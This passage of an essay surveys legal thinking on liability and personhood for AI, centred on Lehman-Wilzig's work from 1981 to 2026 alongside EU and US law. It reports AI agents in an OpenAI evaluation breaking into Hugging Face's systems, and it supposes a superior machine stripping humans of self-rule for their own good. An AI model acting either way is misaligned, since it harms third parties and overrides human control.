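Slavery came back into the discussion in the 2000s, mostly as a question about business. The English lawyer Andrew Katz, in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), and the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, in *Killers, Fridges, and Slaves* (2011), were interested in the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. The master still legally owned it, but the slave could trade with it. If a trading partner sued over a contract, the master generally owed at most the value of the fund, minus the slave's debts to him, plus any profit he had made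 from the deal. A master who had ordered the transaction, or had put the slave in charge of a shop, could be liable for the whole debt.

In a modern version, a company might give a purchasing program a fund of €50,000. If the program orders €80,000 worth of goods that nobody at the company asked for, the supplier can collect the €50,000 but can't collect from the company's other assets. If the company resells the goods at a profit, it must hand over the profit too. The supplier knows in advance how much it is risking, as long as the size of the fund is public. The arrangement doesn't require the program to be a legal person.

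Klaus Heine and Alberto Quintavalla, in *Bridging the Accountability Gap of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describe the Roman rules more fully. They stress that several remedies existed side by side, and that the Romans developed them gradually to balance the interests of owners and trading partners. On this reading, adopting the peculium alone would copy only the part most favorable to owners.

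The fund has two other weaknesses. First, it limited a master's liability for contracts but not for injuries. A supplier can check the size of a fund before doing business, but a teenager shot by a robot guard cannot. To protect strangers, the law would have to require a minimum fund, which is close to compulsory insurance. Second, slaves had a reason to look after the money, because many hoped to buy their freedom with it, while a program has no comparable incentive unless someone designs one into it.

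Nothing in these proposals depends on the 1981 paper. Many European lawyers study Roman law as part of their ordinary education, and Wein had already turned to it independently.

### What legislators and courts did

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that raised the possibility of making machines themselves liable for damage. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. This last option, which became known as electronic personhood, has no exact match among Lehman-Wilzig's categories. Because its purpose was to create something that could pay for damage, it is closest to the slave with a peculium, or to Solum's insured trustee.

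The resolution was not binding, and the proposal soon met opposition. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could hold existing persons responsible for the harm machines caused. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The obvious objection to electronic personhood is that an electronic person can compensate a victim only if somebody gives it money, and if the manufacturer or owner does so, the law could make that company pay the victim directly.

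The European Union instead returned to product liability, the first of Lehman-Wilzig's categories. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive also addresses the defence McNally and Inayatullah predicted, that the robot has reprogrammed itself. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court can presume one. A second proposal would have made it easier to sue over carelessly built or operated AI, but it failed to win agreement and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

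Some American states have gone further and ruled out personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws exclude artificial intelligence together with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. McNally and Inayatullah had grouped much the same things together because they hoped that all of them would gain rights. The statutes rule out treating a machine as a person with diminished capacity, or as a child. They don't settle who pays when a machine does harm, so a court in Idaho could still hold the machine's manufacturer liable for a defect or its owner liable for carelessness. With these laws, legislatures have tried to stop the development that Lehman-Wilzig thought inexorable, although later legislatures could repeal them.

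A California lawsuit may be the first big test of these ideas against a leading AI company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

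Product liability fits these facts poorly. OpenAI had not sold the agents to Hugging Face, and it both made and used them, so the manufacturer and the owner were the same company. The new European directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position either, because it lets only individuals claim compensation. Agency law, which the name "agents" might suggest, would invite OpenAI to argue that the programs had acted on their own rather than on its behalf.

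California's allegation about safeguards avoids that argument because it concerns what OpenAI itself did or failed to do. The closest of Lehman-Wilzig's categories is the law on dangerous animals, particularly the rule for dogs, which also depends on what the owner had reason to expect. But an owner who knows that a dog bites can be liable even after taking every precaution, whereas California alleges that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. That is closer to ordinary negligence, which does not require a court to decide what kind of thing an AI agent is.

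## Lehman-Wilzig's later writing on machines and law

After "Frankenstein Unbound", Lehman-Wilzig did not return to the legal side of the subject for about 25 years. His list of conference papers includes the 1982 talk in Haifa on the philosophical implications of AI, followed by years of work on protest, elections and the news. He came back to intelligent machines in 1998 with a talk in Vienna on automatic translation. In the article that followed, *The Tower of Babel vs the power of babble*, Lehman-Wilzig (2000) predicted that instant translation would increase linguistic variety and yet draw the world's peoples together, with more peace and wider agreement on values. He treats AI as a helpful tool and does not discuss its own responsibility, although an error such as a mistranslated prescription would raise the question of who should pay for the harm.

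### Ancient law for future persons

Lehman-Wilzig returned to machines and the law on 10 December 2006, at a colloquium on the law of "transbemans" in Melbourne Beach, Florida. The host was the Terasem Movement, an organisation founded by the lawyer Martine Rothblatt. Terasem uses "transbemans" for beings that claim human rights and duties but fall outside accepted legal personhood, such as a mind running on a computer, a person revived after long-term preservation, or someone whose DNA differs greatly from that of other people. The published lecture, "Past Imperfect: Ancient Legal Codes and Future Transbeman Law" (Lehman-Wilzig, 2007), is mostly about the first kind. In it he described the 1981 paper as dealing mainly with culpability, and the rights of such beings as "the other side of the coin".

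Lehman-Wilzig looked to ancient law because he expected machines to gain their powers slowly and to remain less than equal to humans for a long time, and ancient societies had detailed rules for people of unequal rank. He argued that the ancients could see that slaves, women and foreigners had the same bodies as everyone else, and ranked them lower for supposed failings of intellect or morals. If so, a machine's lack of flesh need not count against it. But those judgements were false and suited the people who made them, so the precedents are also a warning about how badly a legal system can misjudge a mind when someone benefits from the mistake.

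His list of precedents starts with animals. It omits product liability, the first category in 1981, presumably because nobody asks what rights an ordinary product has. Ancient Jewish law required closer supervision of a dangerous animal, such as an ox that gores, than of a docile sheep. Lehman-Wilzig inferred that the law treated animals as conscious, since otherwise they would need no supervision, but as lacking volition, the ability to choose how to behave. The first inference fails because the Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from around 200 CE, lists the ox as a source of damage alongside an open pit and a fire, and people had to watch those too. The second is doubtful because the Book of Exodus orders the stoning of an ox that kills someone, which looks at least a little like punishment.

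Lehman-Wilzig nevertheless drew his main dividing line between consciousness and volition. By consciousness he meant sentience, not necessarily self-awareness, and he thought it decided a being's basic rights. A machine with volition would no longer belong in the animal category, a step he compared to crossing the Rubicon. In 1981 he had put the decisive step earlier, at the move from product to animal. The later version is more believable, given how long animals have remained property, but he also gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could locate the line. An animal that fights off a predator makes a decision of a sort, and people often act from instinct, hormones or upbringing. A court would need a test of volition that distinguishes people from animals, and he didn't offer one.

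According to Lehman-Wilzig, Jewish law did not make masters pay for harm done by their slaves, because slaves understood the consequences of their actions. Under Roman law, masters were likewise not liable for their slaves' crimes, but they were liable for civil damages, and American slave law followed Rome. He took this to show that the law could recognise a mind in a machine even if the machine started out as property. He left out another reason for the Jewish rule, given in the Mishnah, which is that a slave with a grudge could ruin his master by setting fire to a neighbour's grain. That reason applies only to machines capable of spite, and for other robots the rule would mainly leave victims without compensation.

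Lehman-Wilzig took the category of diminished capacity from English common law, which distinguished mental deficiency, which might follow a stroke, from mental disease, such as insanity. People in either group lost some rights, temporarily or permanently, but nobody could lawfully kill or maim them. A machine might likewise count as fully "human" without having equal rights, though he conceded that the law would need an objective reason for the difference.

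Lehman-Wilzig used children as an example because they can be intelligent and still make poor decisions, and because the law came to protect them by taking rights away. He said medieval Europe treated them as "little adults" who could work for a living and face almost the full force of the law. Historians dispute this picture, and medieval English courts already excused very young children from serious crimes. His point about later protections is sounder, since bans on child labour restrict children and have made most of them better off. He concluded that people who want the best for machines should not demand too much too fast, and that rights and duties should match capabilities.

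He also refined agency, the category he had favoured in 1981, by separating agents from servants. An employer tells a servant how to do a job, as when a butler dresses his master, but tells an agent only what to achieve, as when a pilot flies passengers to another city. He expected AI to move from servant to agent. The more freedom an owner gave a machine, the more easily the owner might avoid paying people it injured by calling it an independent contractor, a possibility Wein had raised.

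### Rights on a scale

Together these precedents suggest a system of graded rights, in which beings have more or fewer rights depending on qualities such as self-consciousness and intelligence. Lehman-Wilzig thought adopting this system for machines could be dangerous for people. Once the law accepts that less capable beings deserve fewer rights, a being far more capable than any human, which he called a "Super-beman", could argue that "relative to it, humans deserve fewer rights or it deserves more". He quoted Hamlet's line about the engineer "hoist with his own petard", meaning blown up by his own bomb.

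The conclusion doesn't follow from every kind of grading. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared the basis of equality to being inside a circle, where all the points are equally inside even though some are nearer the centre. Ordinary law works in much the same way. An adult with a severe mental disorder can lose the right to manage property, but exceptional intelligence doesn't earn anyone an extra vote. A legal system could give fewer rights to machines below some threshold and equal rights to everyone above it, regardless of intelligence.

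A superior being could still question where humans put the threshold. Adults set the voting age without consulting children, and a machine might set a threshold that excluded humans. If sentience is enough for basic rights, people would keep the right not to be killed or tortured, because they wouldn't become less sentient just because machines were more intelligent. Lehman-Wilzig's account suggests that their right to run their own affairs would be most at risk, because it depends on judgement. A machine could cite his history of childhood to argue that it was taking human freedoms away for humanity's own good. A machine powerful enough to impose this loss of freedom would hardly need a legal precedent, so the warning has more force for a period in which machines must still persuade human judges and voters.

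### Custom before legislation

Lehman-Wilzig said he had outlined the lecture without any policy in mind and added one as his thoughts developed. He contrasted two philosophies of how law should develop. In the Jewish and Anglo-Saxon tradition, people first work out how to live with something new, and lawmakers then write down the common practice. In the Roman and modern continental tradition, rulers and educated elites decide what the public needs and legislate from "On High". He wanted the first approach for transbemans. He argued that people readily see a person in anything that behaves a little like one, citing the craze for AIBO, Sony's robot dog. He expected people to lose their fear of transbemans as they got used to them in daily life, and thought early legislation would probably cause a backlash.

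Lehman-Wilzig admitted that the contrast was "perhaps a bit simplistic", and it is, since Roman jurists developed much of their law from individual disputes. The Jewish maxim he quoted, that a law should be one the "public can bear", comes from Talmudic discussions of decrees by rabbis, so it limits legislation from above but doesn't replace it. His prediction of a backlash was more accurate. The European Parliament's suggestion of electronic personhood in 2017 provoked one, although American states later banned AI personhood by legislation before any custom had formed.

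The advice is also hard to reconcile with another part of the lecture. Lehman-Wilzig observed that oppressed people had nearly always won rights by fighting for them, while campaigners for great apes were seeking rights for beings that could not ask. He discussed a Spanish proposal to grant apes certain human rights, and hoped that humans would treat machines in the same spirit and so prevent a robot uprising. For that to work, humans would have to grant the rights before the machines demanded them. But the custom-first policy would also require them to wait until the public was comfortable, which might not happen in time. The policy could also favour machines that are lovable over machines that are sentient. Sony can make a robot dog lovable, but a sentient program that managed a warehouse might win nobody's affection.

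For accidents, the main objection to waiting is that courts learn from cases, and someone has to be harmed before each case can be brought. Another objection is that Lehman-Wilzig had the order backwards. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) treats legal certainty as helping a new technology win public acceptance. It argues that existing law cannot provide this certainty, because liability usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Some AI systems behave in ways that emerge from the interaction of their parts, and they may cause kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen in the legal sense.

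The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, is more confident about judge-made law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce found several ways English private law could already make people or businesses liable for harm involving AI. Employers might be liable for their employees' use of AI, and doctors or lawyers for using it without reasonable skill and care. The taskforce expects the meaning of "reasonable" to change over time, which is close to what Lehman-Wilzig had in mind.

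This gradual method suits frequent, modest harms, where each case can improve the next decision. It works poorly for a product whose first failure could kill many people. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them only after those deaths. Lehman-Wilzig's advice concerned rights, and when he returned to safety he proposed something much like drug approval.

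### Testing before release

In the meantime Lehman-Wilzig had become absorbed in the history of virtuality, which for him included religion, art and money as well as computers. In a draft introduction to his book *Virtuality & Humanity*, he argued that virtual experience is as old as the species and mostly good for it. He treated AI as one of several external tools that would deepen the experience, and thought that biotechnology might turn people into "semi-artificial beings". He had already noted in the lecture that such hybrids would blur the line between those with human rights and those without. In both the book and the lecture, he found old precedents for something that other writers consider new.

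He made his next legal proposal on 17 May 2019 in a talk at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, "Assessing Legal Liability for Harm by Fully Autonomous AI". The abstract, in the programme of *TILTING2019* (2019), begins with the 1981 categories but soon moves on from them. He wrote that deep-learning neural networks had become much more capable and that it was now hard or impossible to understand exactly how they reached a decision. This made it harder to say who was to blame when one caused harm.

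Lehman-Wilzig proposed dividing liability among the manufacturer, the seller and the user, with the manufacturer's share shrinking over time and the user's growing. If a delivery robot ran someone over in its first month, the manufacturer would pay most of the damages, but after five years the owner would. This makes sense if the robot learned bad behaviour from its owner, but it is unfair if the fault was there from the start and took five years to appear, since the owner could not have found it. He also recognised that upgrades complicate the scheme, because they could make an old machine partly new again. The European Union's revised directive, by contrast, keeps liability for learned behaviour with the manufacturer.

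The larger part of the plan was a system of testing at three levels:

- Light testing would take place inside the company. It would have to keep strict records under government-approved protocols, and a company that broke them would be almost automatically liable.
- Medium testing would go to independent laboratories, which would simulate many situations, such as driving in a city or a storm. A financial firewall would separate the laboratory from the developer.
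- Heavy testing would be the job of an expanded patent office or a new Federal Technology Agency. In the agency's version, officials would check the programming, run simulations and finally try the system in the field.

The greater the danger to human life, the stricter the test would be. Armed forces would need at least medium testing, and preferably heavy. If developers followed these procedures, a small tax on the industry could pay for a no-fault fund, and victims could collect without proving that anyone was careless. If the law left testing optional, developers who skipped it would face a heavier burden of proof and a longer compulsory warranty. Sellers would also have to disclose whether buyers could turn a system off and how far it could explain its decisions.

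Careful and careless companies would pay the same flat tax, however, so preventing accidents would depend mostly on the tests. Testing can also cause harm. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

The plan is the kind of top-down legislation he had advised against in 2006. The two positions are compatible if custom should settle what a machine is owed while legislators decide which tests it must pass before release, but he did not draw that distinction in the paper's abstract. He said there that the paper would not address machines with "sentience", which he defined as independent moral agency.

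### The columns

Since October 2020, Lehman-Wilzig has written a weekly column for the *Times of Israel* website. In one undated column, *The Real Long-Term Threat to Israel (and Humanity)*, he put the chances of AI becoming truly conscious, with its own "drive" and self-interest, at "close to zero", except for future AI built from biological materials. *Israel's Real Long-Term Threat (Not What You Think)*, a second undated version, omits the exception.

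He warned that students who rely on AI would stop learning to think, and compared them to someone who sends a robot to the gym to lift weights for them. He cited an experiment in which people wrote essays unaided, with Google Search or with AI. Those who used AI showed the fewest brain connections and could recall almost nothing of "their" essays. The description matches a study of 54 people that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in June 2025, which suggests that the columns date from the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The study measured patterns of electrical activity in the brain while people wrote. It did not show that writing unaided had "added" connections to the brain, as he put it in the second version, or that AI users suffered lasting harm.

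Lehman-Wilzig's worry about lost skills applies even if AI is highly capable. In another undated column, *It AI-n't Going to Work*, he considered a future with hardly any work left for people and still thought they would need college or something like it.

On 13 March 2026 the website published "The First AI War", Lehman-Wilzig's (2026) column about the Israeli and American war against Iran. In another version, *The Israel-Iran War*, he called the attacking side's widespread use of AI the war's real watershed. He feared that armies would eventually let AI decide whom to kill without human supervision, and that it would mistake civilians for combatants or use too much force. He also expected AI to erode the advantage of advanced armies, because training good soldiers takes years, while a poorer country could buy a program off the shelf, much as Ukraine had used drones to offset Russia's numbers.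 He may underrate how much military AI depends on satellites, intelligence and missiles, which are expensive.

He ended with the line from *Hamlet* that he had used in Florida, about a bomb blowing up its maker. In 2006 the danger was that a superior machine might turn a legal principle against the people who made it, whereas in 2026 it was that a human enemy might do so with a weapon. He favoured international norms that preserve human control, and regretted that China would not accept formal limits. Custom would be a bad guide here, because the first customs would be whatever armies had become used to doing in wartime.

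Lehman-Wilzig's position has changed greatly since 1981, when he argued that machines were coming to meet the criteria for life and asked whether shooting one might be murder. In 2006 he still took conscious machines seriously enough to discuss their rights, and suggested that biological chips might remove one objection to granting them. By the first "close to zero" column, he allowed only a biological route to consciousness. He mentions the 1981 article in both versions of that column as proof of his expertise, but doesn't explain why he now thinks conscious machines so unlikely or acknowledge that he once took a different view. Such a confident estimate needs an argument, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness.

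Lehman-Wilzig's concern about harm still applies to machines without consciousness, since they can still run someone over or pick the wrong target. Most of his earlier legal categories fit such machines less well. Slaves, children and people of diminished capacity were useful comparisons because they have minds. For a machine without a mind, the courts would be left with product liability, strict liability of the kind that applies to animals, and perhaps agency.
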